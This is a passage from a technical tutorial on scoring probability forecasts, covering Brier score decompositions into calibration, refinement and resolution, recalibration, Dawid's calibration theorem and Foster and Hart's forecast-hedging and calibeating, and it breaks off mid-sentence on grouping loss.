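Sufficiency depends less on the observer than calibration does. Suppose two people agree that C says 0.9 on 90% of wet days and on 10% of dry days, but one thinks the base rate of rain is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 0.2. C is calibrated for the first person but not for the second, for whom the probability of rain after C says 0.9 is $0.18/(0.18+0.08)$, or about 0.69. Both will still agree that C is sufficient for B if they agree on how B's forecasts are distributed on wet and dry days, because the definition of sufficiency does not involve the base rate.

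## Splitting a score into calibration and refinement

Refinement ranks only calibrated forecasters, and few real forecasters are exactly calibrated. A proper score can rank any forecaster, but the average loss alone does not show whether the forecaster states miscalibrated probabilities or fails to separate wet days from dry ones. Each fault adds a separate amount to the loss, and $\nu$ and $\rho$ determine both amounts.

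### The Brier score in two parts

The algebra that proved the Brier score proper also splits it. On the days when a forecaster says $x$, the observed frequency $\rho(x)$ takes the place of the believed probability $p$, so the average loss is $(x-\rho(x))^2 + \rho(x)(1-\rho(x))$. Weighting each forecast by how often the forecaster uses it gives the score for the whole record:

$$S = \underbrace{\sum_x \nu(x)\,\bigl(x-\rho(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\sum_x \nu(x)\,\rho(x)\bigl(1-\rho(x)\bigr)}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

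In the 100-day record, the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 are each 0.1 away from their observed frequencies, so the calibration error, the squared distance, is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The refinement error is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ in both groups. The two errors add up to 0.22, the Brier score found earlier.

If the forecaster keeps the two groups of days but says something else on them, only the calibration error changes:

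| Stated on the drier and the wetter days | Calibration error (squared distance) | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (the actual record) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The forecaster in the bottom row separates the days as well as the others do, but has the labels backwards.

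The forecaster affects refinement error by choosing which days get the same forecast. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, remarks that this error seems to be outside the forecaster's control, because it contains $\rho$ but not $x$, and the weather decides the outcomes. If every group of days with the same forecast is either all wet or all dry, the refinement error is zero, whatever numbers the forecaster assigns to the groups. Yates's deliberately absurd example is an analyst who gives only even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) to days when the Dow Jones average will rise, and only odd tenths to the rest. In a milder example from *Calibeating*, a paper on forecasting strategies, it rains on odd days only, and the forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. The refinement error is 0 and the calibration error is 1/16.

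The meteorologist Sanders was apparently the first to split the Brier score in this way, according to Yates. He did so in 1963, almost twenty years before DeGroot and Fienberg.

### Murphy's three parts

When an event is rare, it is easy to get a low loss, as in the credit ratings. To compare forecasters who work in different places, it helps to separate out the part of each forecaster's loss that comes from the local climate. Murphy did this in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

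The observed frequencies average to the base rate $\mu$, so their variance is

$$\sum_x \nu(x)\,\bigl(\rho(x)-\mu\bigr)^2 = \sum_x \nu(x)\,\rho(x)^2 - \mu^2.$$

The refinement error is $\mu - \sum_x \nu(x)\,\rho(x)^2$. Substituting for the sum of squares gives

$$\sum_x \nu(x)\,\rho(x)\bigl(1-\rho(x)\bigr) = \underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_x \nu(x)\,\bigl(\rho(x)-\mu\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

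The Brier score is therefore calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. For the 100-day record this is $0.01 - 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22$. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who states the base rate every day. Resolution is how much a forecaster lowers that score, before calibration error is added, by sorting the days into groups in which the event occurs at different rates.

Yates shows why the third term, uncertainty, matters with an example of two diagnosticians who see different patients. A has a better Brier score than B, 0.13 compared with 0.23, but only 10% of A's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of B's. The uncertainty is therefore 0.09 for A and 0.2475 for B, which is the score each would get by always forecasting their own base rate. A did 0.04 worse than that, and B did 0.0175 better.

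Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gets the same three terms from the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts for the same days: the original forecasts, those forecasts with each $x$ replaced by $\rho(x)$, and the base rate every day. In the 100-day record these scores are 0.22, 0.21 and 0.25. Calibration error is the first minus the second (0.01), resolution is the third minus the second (0.04), and uncertainty is the third (0.25).

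In this form, the comparison need not be with the base rate. Siegert uses a relative of the Brier score for numerical quantities to score forecasts of Europe's average summer temperature from 1983 to 2009. Compared with the average climate, the forecasts have a resolution of 0.079 degrees. But summers were getting warmer, and a simple forecast based on the previous summer does better than the average climate. Compared with that simple forecast, the original forecasts have a resolution of only 0.043 degrees. A high resolution may therefore be partly due to an easy benchmark.

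### DeGroot and Fienberg's theorem

DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every proper score can be split into calibration and refinement, although the derivation for the Brier score depends on the algebra of squares. They announced the theorem in their 1983 article in *The Statistician* and gave the proof in the technical report of that September.

Let $\ell_x(p) = p\,L_1(x) + (1-p)\,L_0(x)$ be the expected loss from announcing $x$ when the frequency of rain is $p$, and let $e(p) = \ell_p(p)$ be the expected loss from announcing $p$ itself. The theorem states that

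$$S = \underbrace{\sum_x \nu(x)\,\bigl[\ell_x(\rho(x)) - e(\rho(x))\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\sum_x \nu(x)\,e(\rho(x))}_{\text{refinement error}},$$

that the calibration error is never negative, and that, if the score is strictly proper, it is zero only for a calibrated forecaster and $e$ is strictly concave.

The equation holds because the terms in $e$ cancel and leave $\sum_x \nu(x)\,\ell_x(\rho(x))$, which is the definition of the average loss. The calibration error is never negative because the score is proper. When rain has frequency $\rho$, announcing $\rho$ minimizes the expected loss, so $\ell_x(\rho) \ge e(\rho)$. Under a strictly proper score, the two are equal only if $x = \rho$.

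As before, $e$ is concave because it is the minimum of the straight lines $\ell_x$. For any point $p$, the line $\ell_p$ meets $e$ at $p$ and never goes below $e$. If $e$ were straight over some interval around $p$, the two would therefore coincide over the whole interval, and announcing $p$ would be optimal for every frequency in it. Strict propriety rules this out, so $e$ is strictly concave.

The second sum can be called refinement error because the function in it is concave. Suppose a forecaster merges two groups of days by giving both the same forecast. The frequency of rain in the merged group is a weighted average of the two original frequencies, and a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function. The refinement error therefore cannot fall. Merging the two groups in the 100-day record raises it from 0.21 to 0.25 under the Brier score.

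On a graph of $e$, the line $\ell_x$ is the tangent to the curve at $x$, and the calibration error for a group of days is the height of this tangent above the curve at $\rho(x)$. For the Brier score, $e(p) = p(1-p)$. Suppose $x = 0.2$ and $\rho(x) = 0.3$. The tangent has height 0.16 at 0.2 and slope 0.6, so its height at 0.3 is 0.22. The curve's height there is 0.21, so the calibration error is 0.01.

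Because DeGroot and Fienberg wrote scores as rewards, their function $\varphi$ is $-e$, which is convex. Their calibration component is at most zero and reaches zero for a calibrated forecaster. They would write the score for the 100-day record as $-0.22 = -0.01 - 0.21$.

The calibration term can be negative if the score is improper. Under the absolute difference, which is improper, the record scored 0.38 and the calibrated forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 scored 0.42. The equation still holds, but the "calibration error" is now $-0.04$. A forecaster could lower their loss by becoming less calibrated, so the term no longer measures an error.

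### Divergence and entropy

Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, put the split in the form that machine-learning papers now use. He was working on weather forecasts and learned only late in writing the paper that DeGroot and Fienberg had already dealt with two-outcome events. He noted that their result was not widely known among atmospheric scientists. His proof covers any finite number of outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow and sunshine. DeGroot and Fienberg had stated in their 1983 report that the theorem extends to several outcomes, but did not write out a proof.

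In Bröcker's version the forecast $x$, the observed frequencies $\rho$ and the base rates $\mu$ are lists of probabilities, one for each outcome. The *entropy* $e(\rho)$ is the expected loss from stating $\rho$ when $\rho$ is correct. The *divergence* $d(x,\rho)$ is the extra expected loss from stating $x$ instead. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over forecasts,

$$S = \mathbb{E}\,d(x,\rho) + \mathbb{E}\,e(\rho) = \mathbb{E}\,d(x,\rho) - \mathbb{E}\,d(\mu,\rho) + e(\mu).$$

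The first form is the split into calibration error and refinement error. The second follows because the expected loss from stating $\mu$ is linear in the frequencies. Someone who states $\mu$ every day therefore has an average loss of $e(\mu)$, and $\mathbb{E}\,d(\mu,\rho)$ is the amount by which this exceeds the refinement error. It generalizes Murphy's resolution to any proper score. For events with two outcomes, the Brier and logarithmic scores give:

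| Score | Entropy $e(\rho)$ | Divergence $d(x,\rho)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | $\rho(1-\rho)$ | $(x-\rho)^2$ |
| Logarithmic | $-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$ | $\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{x}+(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-x}$ |

The logarithmic entries are Shannon's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, both from information theory. For the 100-day record, the logarithmic calibration error is 0.028 and the refinement error is 0.611, which add up to a score of 0.639. The same score split into three parts is $0.028 - 0.082 + 0.693$.

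A divergence, unlike a distance, need not be symmetric. Under the logarithmic score, the divergence is 0.028 when the forecast is 0.2 and the frequency is 0.3, but 0.026 when the two are swapped. It is infinite when the forecast is 0 and the frequency is above 0. The refinement error remains finite even then, so a forecaster with an infinite logarithmic score may still be separating the days well.

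Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten inputs and three classes. The classifier gives four of the inputs the probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0). Three of these belong to the first class and one to the second. It gives the other six (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and one belongs to the first class, three to the second and two to the third. The observed frequencies are therefore (3/4, 1/4, 0) and (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). The Brier score, with squared differences summed over the classes, is 0.712, of which 0.195 is calibration error and 0.517 is refinement error. The logarithmic score of 1.12 splits into 0.29 and 0.83. Most of the calibration error comes from the second group, where the classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.6 but only one input in six belongs to it.

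Bröcker also connected resolution with sufficiency. One forecaster is sufficient for another if adding noise to the first's forecasts can reproduce the second's. The first then has at least as much resolution as the second, and the difference is the average divergence between the frequencies of rain given each forecast. For example, C says 0.1 or 0.9, and the announcer adds noise that turns these forecasts into B's 0.3 and 0.7. Their Brier resolutions are 0.16 for C and 0.04 for the announcer. The announcer's forecast differs from C's by 0.2 on three quarters of days and by 0.6 on the rest, so the average squared difference is $0.75 \times 0.04 + 0.25 \times 0.36 = 0.12$, which equals the resolution lost by adding noise.

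A better-informed forecaster can still get a worse score. For example, a timid forecaster might separate the days exactly as C does, but say 0.45 instead of 0.1 and 0.55 instead of 0.9. The refinement error is only 0.09, but the calibration error is $0.35^2 = 0.1225$. The total of 0.2125 is slightly worse than B's 0.21, although B knows far less about the weather. Bröcker points out that a score can rank uncalibrated forecasters either way, even if one is sufficient for the other.

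### Replacing each forecast by its observed frequency

A listener who knows that it rains on 90% of the days when the timid forecaster says "0.55" can still use the forecaster's knowledge by acting on 0.9. DeGroot and Fienberg ask how well such a listener can do with no weather data of their own. On the days when the forecaster says $x$, rain has frequency $\rho(x)$, so by propriety the listener minimizes expected loss by announcing $\rho(x)$. Choosing at random between several announcements does not help, because the expected loss is then an average of the expected losses of those announcements.

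The new forecasts are calibrated, and their refinement error is the same as before, even if two old forecasts had the same observed frequency and are now identical. The expected loss therefore never rises, and it falls by exactly the calibration error, from 0.22 to 0.21 for the 100-day record and from 0.2125 to 0.09 for the timid forecaster. The replacement is the same for every strictly proper score, so the listener does not need to know which score someone will use.

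If forecasters may use only certain values, the listener should pick the permitted value with the lowest expected loss. DeGroot and Fienberg call the result "almost well-calibrated" relative to the score. Under this restriction, the best value can depend on the score. For example, if the only permitted values are 0, 0.5 and 1 and the observed frequency is 0.2, the best value under the Brier score is 0, with an expected loss of 0.20 against 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. Under the logarithmic score, the best value is 0.5, because a forecast of 0 would have an infinite expected loss.

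DeGroot and Fienberg saw this result as a reason to recalibrate forecasters, as Lindley, Tversky and Brown had suggested in 1979. But the guarantee holds only if the listener knows $\rho$, and in practice the listener has to estimate it from past days.

Suppose the true frequency of rain on the forecaster's 0.2 days is $p = 0.3$, and the listener estimates it from $n$ independent past days. The estimate has variance $p(1-p)/n$. If the listener uses it as the forecast from then on, the expected Brier loss on future days is

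$$p(1-p) + \frac{p(1-p)}{n} = 0.21 + \frac{0.21}{n}.$$

Keeping the forecast of 0.2 gives an expected loss of $0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22$. Replacing it therefore lowers the expected loss only if $n$ is more than 21. With 50 past days, replacement gives an expected loss of 0.214, which is better than 0.22, but with 10 it gives 0.231, which is worse. If the forecaster was already calibrated, replacement can only raise the expected loss. A calibrated forecast of 0.2 will be followed by at least 15 wet days out of 50 about 6% of the time, and a listener who then switched to 0.3 would raise their expected loss from 0.16 to 0.17.

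This extra loss does not show up in the past record. The average loss on the same 50 days used for the estimate is expected to be 0.206, which is lower than even a listener who knew $p$ could expect in future. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds the same bias in general, with the split of a finite sample's score overstating what recalibration could achieve. The extreme case is a forecaster who never uses the same number twice. Every observed frequency is then 0 or 1, the refinement error is zero, and the "recalibrated" forecasts fit the past perfectly but are worthless for predicting the future. Most classifiers are in this position because their outputs vary continuously.

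### Calibration error as the loss that recalibration removes

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, turn the effect of recalibration into a definition. Let $f$ be a classifier and $\text{Risk}(f)$ its expected loss under a proper score. Let $g$ be any function that takes the classifier's probabilities and returns new ones, and write $g \circ f$ for the classifier followed by $g$. Then

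$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g\, \text{Risk}(g \circ f),$$

$$\text{calibration error} = \text{Risk}(f) - \min_g\, \text{Risk}(g \circ f).$$

Calibration error is the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove, and refinement error is the loss that would remain. The best recalibration function $g$ replaces each forecast with the class frequencies observed when that forecast was given. Uncertainty is the lowest risk a constant forecast can achieve, and resolution is that risk minus the refinement error.

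The argument for the formula is essentially DeGroot and Fienberg's earlier argument about the listener. Bröcker had also shown that the recalibrated forecast has the best expected score among all forecasts for which the original is sufficient, and *Calibeating* likewise describes the refinement part of the Brier score as a minimum over relabelings. Berta and colleagues state the result for any proper loss and any number of classes. They conclude that one can estimate the two errors by fitting a recalibration function on held-out data and seeing how far the loss falls, without having to estimate $\rho$ at every forecast. They use this to decide when to stop training a network.

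The answer then depends on which functions $g$ are allowed. Take the forecaster who says 0.8 on the drier days and 0.2 on the wetter ones. The best $g$ reverses the order of the forecasts and lowers the Brier score from 0.46 to 0.21. If $g$ may never decrease as the forecast rises, as in several common recalibration methods, the best $g$ maps both forecasts to 0.5, for a score of 0.25. This restriction therefore leads us to count 0.04 of calibration error as refinement error. Few classifiers rank cases backwards, so the restriction usually adds less than 0.04 to the score.

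The identity also shows that no recalibration can lower the refinement error. Any function applied after $g$ still gives a function of $f$'s output, so the minimum already includes it. However, $g$ can raise the refinement error if it merges forecasts that should stay separate. Meteorologists have long had the same rule of thumb, which Zhu and Ebert state as follows: statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability, but it cannot improve resolution.

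### What different fields call the parts

Meteorologists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers use different names for these terms, and sometimes use the same word for opposite things. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, the psychologists Merkle and Hartman (2018) call Murphy's resolution "discrimination". The table gives the main variants, with a dash where a source has no separate name for a term.

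| Source | Calibration error | Refinement error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, according to Silva Filho and colleagues | validity | sharpness | – |
| Sanders, according to Yates | reliability | resolution | – |
| Murphy | reliability | – | resolution |
| Yates | reliability-in-the-small | Sanders resolution | Murphy resolution |
| DeGroot and Fienberg | measure of calibration | measure of refinement | – |
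| Bröcker | reliability | – | resolution, sharpness |
| Merkle and Hartman | calibration, miscalibration | – | discrimination |
| Silva Filho and colleagues | calibration loss | refinement loss | – |
| Berta and colleagues | calibration error | refinement error | sharpness |

"Resolution" is the most confusing term in the older literature, because Sanders's resolution is a loss, so lower is better, while Murphy's is an improvement on the base rate, so higher is better. Yates added their names to the term to distinguish the two. "Reliability" is also confusing, because a forecaster with a large reliability term is unreliable. Merkle and Hartman suggest "miscalibration" as a better label.

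"Sharpness" has a third meaning besides the two in the table. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use it to mean how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster who says 0 or 1 every day is as sharp as possible, even if the forecasts are worthless. For rain forecasts, this kind of sharpness can be measured by the variance of the forecasts. In the 100-day record, the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.09, but the resolution is only 0.04 because the observed frequencies are closer together than the forecasts. Variance and resolution are equal when the forecaster is calibrated, because the forecasts then match the observed frequencies. Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, which for rain forecasts under the Brier score means minimizing refinement error.

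## What calibration alone does not show

Calibration error can be zero while refinement error is anything from zero up to the uncertainty of the base rate. A forecaster who states the base rate every day is easy to spot, because the forecast never changes. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also produce a calibrated record with many different forecasts, which looks much more like skill. Even a skilled, calibrated forecaster can be far off on individual cases, because errors in opposite directions cancel among cases with the same forecast.

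### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid's 1982 theorem concerns a forecaster whose probabilities are *coherent*, meaning they obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets the forecaster regards as fair can guarantee a loss. Such a forecaster starts with a distribution $\Pi$ over every possible future course of the weather. Each day they state the probability of rain tomorrow under $\Pi$, conditional on everything that has happened so far.

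Now pick some days on which to check the forecasts. Any rule will do if it uses only what the forecaster knows when making the forecast. It could pick every day, every day after a storm, or every day with a forecast between 0.29 and 0.31. After $n$ such days, let $p_n$ be the share that were wet and $\pi_n$ the average forecast. If the rule picks infinitely many days, then $\Pi$ gives probability one to

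$$p_n - \pi_n \to 0.$$

In particular, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30% of the days when they say 0.3.

Each day's error in the proof is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Under $\Pi$, the expected error given everything known beforehand is zero, so errors on different days are uncorrelated. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of $n$ errors has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000. Dawid used a convergence theorem for martingales, which are sums of errors of this type, to show that the average goes to zero with probability one. The rule for selecting days must not depend on those days' outcomes, since someone who picked only dry days could make any forecaster look bad.

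Dawid thought that his theorem had "destructive implications" for coherence. Suppose that each day a forecaster states a temperature and gives tomorrow's maximum a probability of 1/2 of exceeding it. Under $\Pi$ the results are independent tosses of a fair coin, so the chance that the maximum exceeds the stated temperature on 80 or more of the first 100 days is less than one in a billion. If this happened, an onlooker would conclude that the forecaster guesses too low. The coherent forecaster cannot conclude this, because they have already taken those 100 days into account in choosing tomorrow's temperature, and adjusting it would mean giving one event two probabilities on the same information.

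A coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated, but no sensible forecaster is that sure. Dawid wanted a theory of rational belief to include some form of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that might happen. He proposed treating one's own $\Pi$ like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and replace when its record turns bad. He admitted that this is incoherent and that the replacement might do no better.

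### Replies to Dawid

Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, accepted the theorem but did not find it troubling. Coherence is a weak requirement, since someone who is certain of rain on every odd day and of dry weather on every even day is coherent. Nobody has a $\Pi$, because writing one down would require a forecaster to foresee every observation that might ever matter, including meteorological theories not yet invented, and decide now how each would change their forecasts. A forecaster who had done this would already have planned for the bad run and would have no reason to depart from the plan.

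The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without such feedback, coherent people expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose someone is about to answer fifty questions on Hungarian history. They think they are equally likely to know the subject well, and get each answer right with probability 0.9, or to know it badly, and get each one right with probability 0.5. Without feedback, they should give each answer a 0.7 probability of being right, yet they expect to get either about 90% or about 50% right. With feedback, their forecasts would soon move to about 0.9 or 0.5.

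Most laboratory studies of calibration gave no feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspected that the overconfidence found in these studies was real, but they thought that training people to be calibrated might be misplaced effort.

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, Seidenfeld (1985) used the theorem to argue against calibration rather than coherence. If every coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, then long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. Over a short run, judging forecasters by calibration gives them a reason to misreport their probabilities, because calibration error on its own is an improper score.

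For example, a forecaster has said 0.5 on nine days, four of them wet, and now believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9. If they say 0.9, the calibration error over the ten days (mean squared distance) has an expected value of 0.012. If they say 0.5, the expected value is only 0.001, because rain tomorrow would bring the record for 0.5 to exactly five wet days in ten. The honest forecast does better on the Brier score, with an expected loss for tomorrow of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for saying 0.5.

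Recalibrating people also has a limit. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) considers a function $f$ that replaces every probability a person states, whatever the event. Suppose exactly one of five equally likely outcomes will happen. A coherent person gives each a probability of 0.2. If $f$ turned 0.2 into 0.3, the five new probabilities would add up to 1.5, so $f(0.2)$ must be 0.2. The probability that one of two particular outcomes happens must then stay at 0.4. The same argument with $n$ equally likely outcomes gives $f(k/n) = k/n$ for every fraction. So if such a function improves a person's numbers, those numbers were not coherent probabilities.

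This argument does not apply to corrections for one type of event. A meteorologist who overpredicts rain can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the matching 20% chance of dry weather to 30%. Recalibrating a spam filter's probability of spam is harmless for the same reason.

### Calibration whatever the weather does

Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that some coherent distribution would be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985) ruled this out in one page, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. In the counterexample, the chance of rain depends on the forecast $x$. It is $x + 1/2$ if $x$ is at most one half, and $1 - x$ if $x$ is higher. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 20% of those with a forecast of 0.8, and no forecast equals the frequency of rain on the days it is issued.

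Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, use an even simpler sequence, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast then differs from the observed frequency of rain on the days it was issued by at least 0.5. Such a sequence exists for any deterministic method, coherent or not, because the past fixes the next forecast. This is consistent with Dawid's theorem because $\Pi$ gave each day's actual outcome a probability of at most one half, and so gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero.

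A forecaster can defeat this opponent by choosing at random. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, who may know the forecaster's method but not how today's coin will land. They proved that a randomizing forecaster can bring forecasts and observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever Nature does. One proof, which they credit to Sergiu Hart, goes like this:

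1. Allow only certain forecasts, such as multiples of 0.01, and a long but finite number of days. Each player then has finitely many strategies.
2. Suppose Nature had to reveal its strategy first. The forecaster could work out the true probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest allowed value, and be calibrated apart from rounding and luck.
3. In a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, hearing the opponent's strategy first gives no advantage once both may randomize. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does just as well without hearing Nature's.

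This proves that a strategy exists but does not describe it. Foster and Hart's *forecast-hedging* gives an explicit one, which makes today's errors tend to offset past errors. For each allowed forecast, the forecaster tracks the gap, meaning the observed frequency minus the forecast. The gap at 0 cannot be negative and the gap at 1 cannot be positive, so there is either a forecast with no gap, which the forecaster can safely use, or two neighbouring forecasts where the gap changes from positive to negative.

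Say the gap is $+0.02$ at 0.6 and $-0.01$ at 0.7. The forecaster says 0.6 with probability 1/3 and 0.7 with probability 2/3, so the forecast with the larger gap gets the smaller probability. Multiplying the old gap by the new error shows whether the day makes things worse (positive) or better (negative):

| Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (probability 1/3) | $0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.008$ | $0.02 \times (-0.6) = -0.012$ |
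| 0.7 (probability 2/3) | $-0.01 \times 0.3 = -0.003$ | $-0.01 \times (-0.7) = 0.007$ |
| Average | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

The average harm is the same either way, so Nature cannot gain by choosing. The harm is also proportional to the distance between neighbouring forecasts, so a finer list of forecasts can make it as small as one likes. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives a bound for the best procedures of this type. With rain forecasts in tenths, their expected calibration error (mean squared distance) is below 0.014 after 10,000 days and below 0.004 after 100,000, whatever the weather.

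Foster and Hart suggest the word "backcasting" for this procedure, because it only makes up for errors in the past record and does not predict the weather. They add that since calibration on yes-or-no events is so easy to get, it is unsurprising that election forecasters and betting markets often have it.

Other versions of the game change what the forecaster must hide. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the calibration error of randomized strategies shrinks in general no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ days. They get a faster rate without randomization by letting the forecaster state a narrow interval and counting only the end nearer the outcome. If the forecaster in the example said "0.6 to 0.7", a rainy day would count towards 0.7, where it has rained too rarely, and a dry day towards 0.6, where it has rained too often.

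Foster and Hart instead relax the test by pooling days with nearly equal forecasts. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, a forecaster who alternates between 49.9% and 50% is badly miscalibrated when the two forecasts are counted separately. When they are pooled, the forecasts average about 50% and it rains half the time. Under this *continuous calibration*, a deterministic method can succeed even if each day's weather depends in any way on that day's forecast.

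### Gaining calibration without losing expertise

If anyone can be calibrated, calibration cannot be used to identify an expert. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* recommends judging forecasters by the whole Brier score, which includes refinement error as well as calibration error. In the paper's main example, it rains only on odd days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, and another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

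If rain is a fair coin toss each day, no forecasting method has an expected Brier score below 0.25. A lower expected score requires a pattern in the weather and a forecaster who has noticed it. Suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days, so that a first wet day is followed by a second with probability 0.9, and a second wet day is followed by a dry one with probability 0.9. A forecaster who gives one probability of rain after first wet days and a different one after second wet days has a refinement error of only 0.09 on those forecasts, even if neither probability matches how often rain follows.

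An expert who switched to forecast-hedging would gain calibration but lose this knowledge. With hindsight, the expert could have both by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency of rain on the days it was given. This is harder to do day by day, because the final frequencies are still unknown and may drift. *Calibeating* instead replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the *previous* days with that forecast. The new forecasts "calibeat" the expert, meaning that in the long run their Brier score is no higher than the expert's refinement error.

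The earlier forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days has a Brier score of 0.0625 in the odd-and-even weather. Suppose someone copies the first two forecasts and then follows the rule, saying 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Their total loss is at most 0.125, so their average loss goes to zero.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the weather or the expert. The rule falls short only because, on the $j$th day with a given forecast, it uses the average of the first $j-1$ outcomes, when the average that includes the new outcome would have fitted better. Under the Brier score, this adds at most $1/j$ to the loss. Over 1,000 days with the same forecast, the total is at most $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/1000$, or about 7.5, which is 0.0075 a day. The earlier calculation for a listener with few past days assumed that those days were independent draws with a fixed chance of rain,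 but this bound holds even if the outcomes are chosen to make the rule do badly.

The new forecasts may not be calibrated. To get both properties, one can run a separate randomized calibration procedure for each probability the expert uses, such as one for the days when the expert says 0.7 and another for the days when they say 0.8.

Calibration is still worth having. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were miscalibrated for years, so the team that ordered stock had learned to buy more than the forecast amount. When a calibrated and much more accurate neural network replaced the old model, the retailer lost money until the team stopped making this correction.

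### Other scores and other decisions

All these guarantees were for the Brier score. In 2026 Foster and Hart asked whether they also hold for other scores, and found that the calibration guarantee extends to every bounded proper score. If a proper score's losses vary by no more than $M$, the calibration error measured by that score is at most $M\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the calibration error in squared distance. A procedure that sends $K$ to zero therefore sends this error to zero too. The result does not cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

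Calibeating does not always survive. Foster and Hart's counterexample has ten days:

| Days | Weather | Expert | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | dry | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | dry | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6, 7, 8 | wet | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | wet | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10 | dry | 0.8 | 0 |

Both forecasters are calibrated. The challenger has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, and so calibeats the expert. The expert is very slightly better under the spherical score, another bounded proper score, at 0.1754 against 0.1757. The expert's advantage is much larger for someone who only has to bet on rain or no rain. They will be wrong on 20% of days if they follow the expert and on 30% if they follow the challenger. Neither forecaster is more refined than the other, as with forecasters A and D earlier.

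The challenger forecast 0.5 on three dry days when the expert said 0.2 and on three wet days when the expert said 0.8. Foster and Hart's remedy, *complete calibeating*, requires the new forecast to match the frequency of rain for every combination of old and new forecast. The challenger fails this test because it never rained on the days when the expert said 0.2 and the challenger said 0.5. A procedure that passes the test calibeats the expert under every bounded proper score. Running a separate calibration procedure for each forecast value the expert uses is enough to pass.

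The simpler rule of repeating past frequencies works for every score whose losses change smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail when the losses jump. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the expert always gives the same forecast. The past frequency of rain is one half before each dry day (taking one half as the first forecast) and below one half before each wet day. Someone who bets on rain whenever the forecast is at least one half loses every bet, while someone who always bets on rain wins half the time.

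These results also apply to decisions, because any decision with bounded payoffs gives rise to a bounded proper score. Foster and Hart show that the calibration error under that score exactly equals the decision maker's *regret*, meaning how much higher their payoff would have been if they had chosen, with hindsight, the best fixed action for each forecast. Calibrated forecasts therefore leave no regret in the long run, whatever the decision. If the forecasts also completely calibeat an expert, the decision maker can ignore the expert without loss. Foster and Hart note that Chen et al. and Fichtl et al. also extended calibeating to general proper losses in 2026.

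### Errors that cancel within a forecast

Any classifier can have the same problem as the challenger's forecasts of 0.5. Suppose a classifier gives every patient in two equally large groups a 0.7 probability of having a disease, and 90% of the first group and 50% of the second have it. Overall, 70% of the patients have the disease, so the classifier is calibrated and its point in the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. But its probability is 0.2 too low for the first group and 0.2 too high for the second.

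Let $q$ be the true probability of the event given everything in the classifier's input. Among cases with the same forecast, $q$ may vary around the observed frequency $\rho$. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, named the resulting loss *grouping loss*. For the Brier score it is the average of $(\rho - q)^2$, and the full split is

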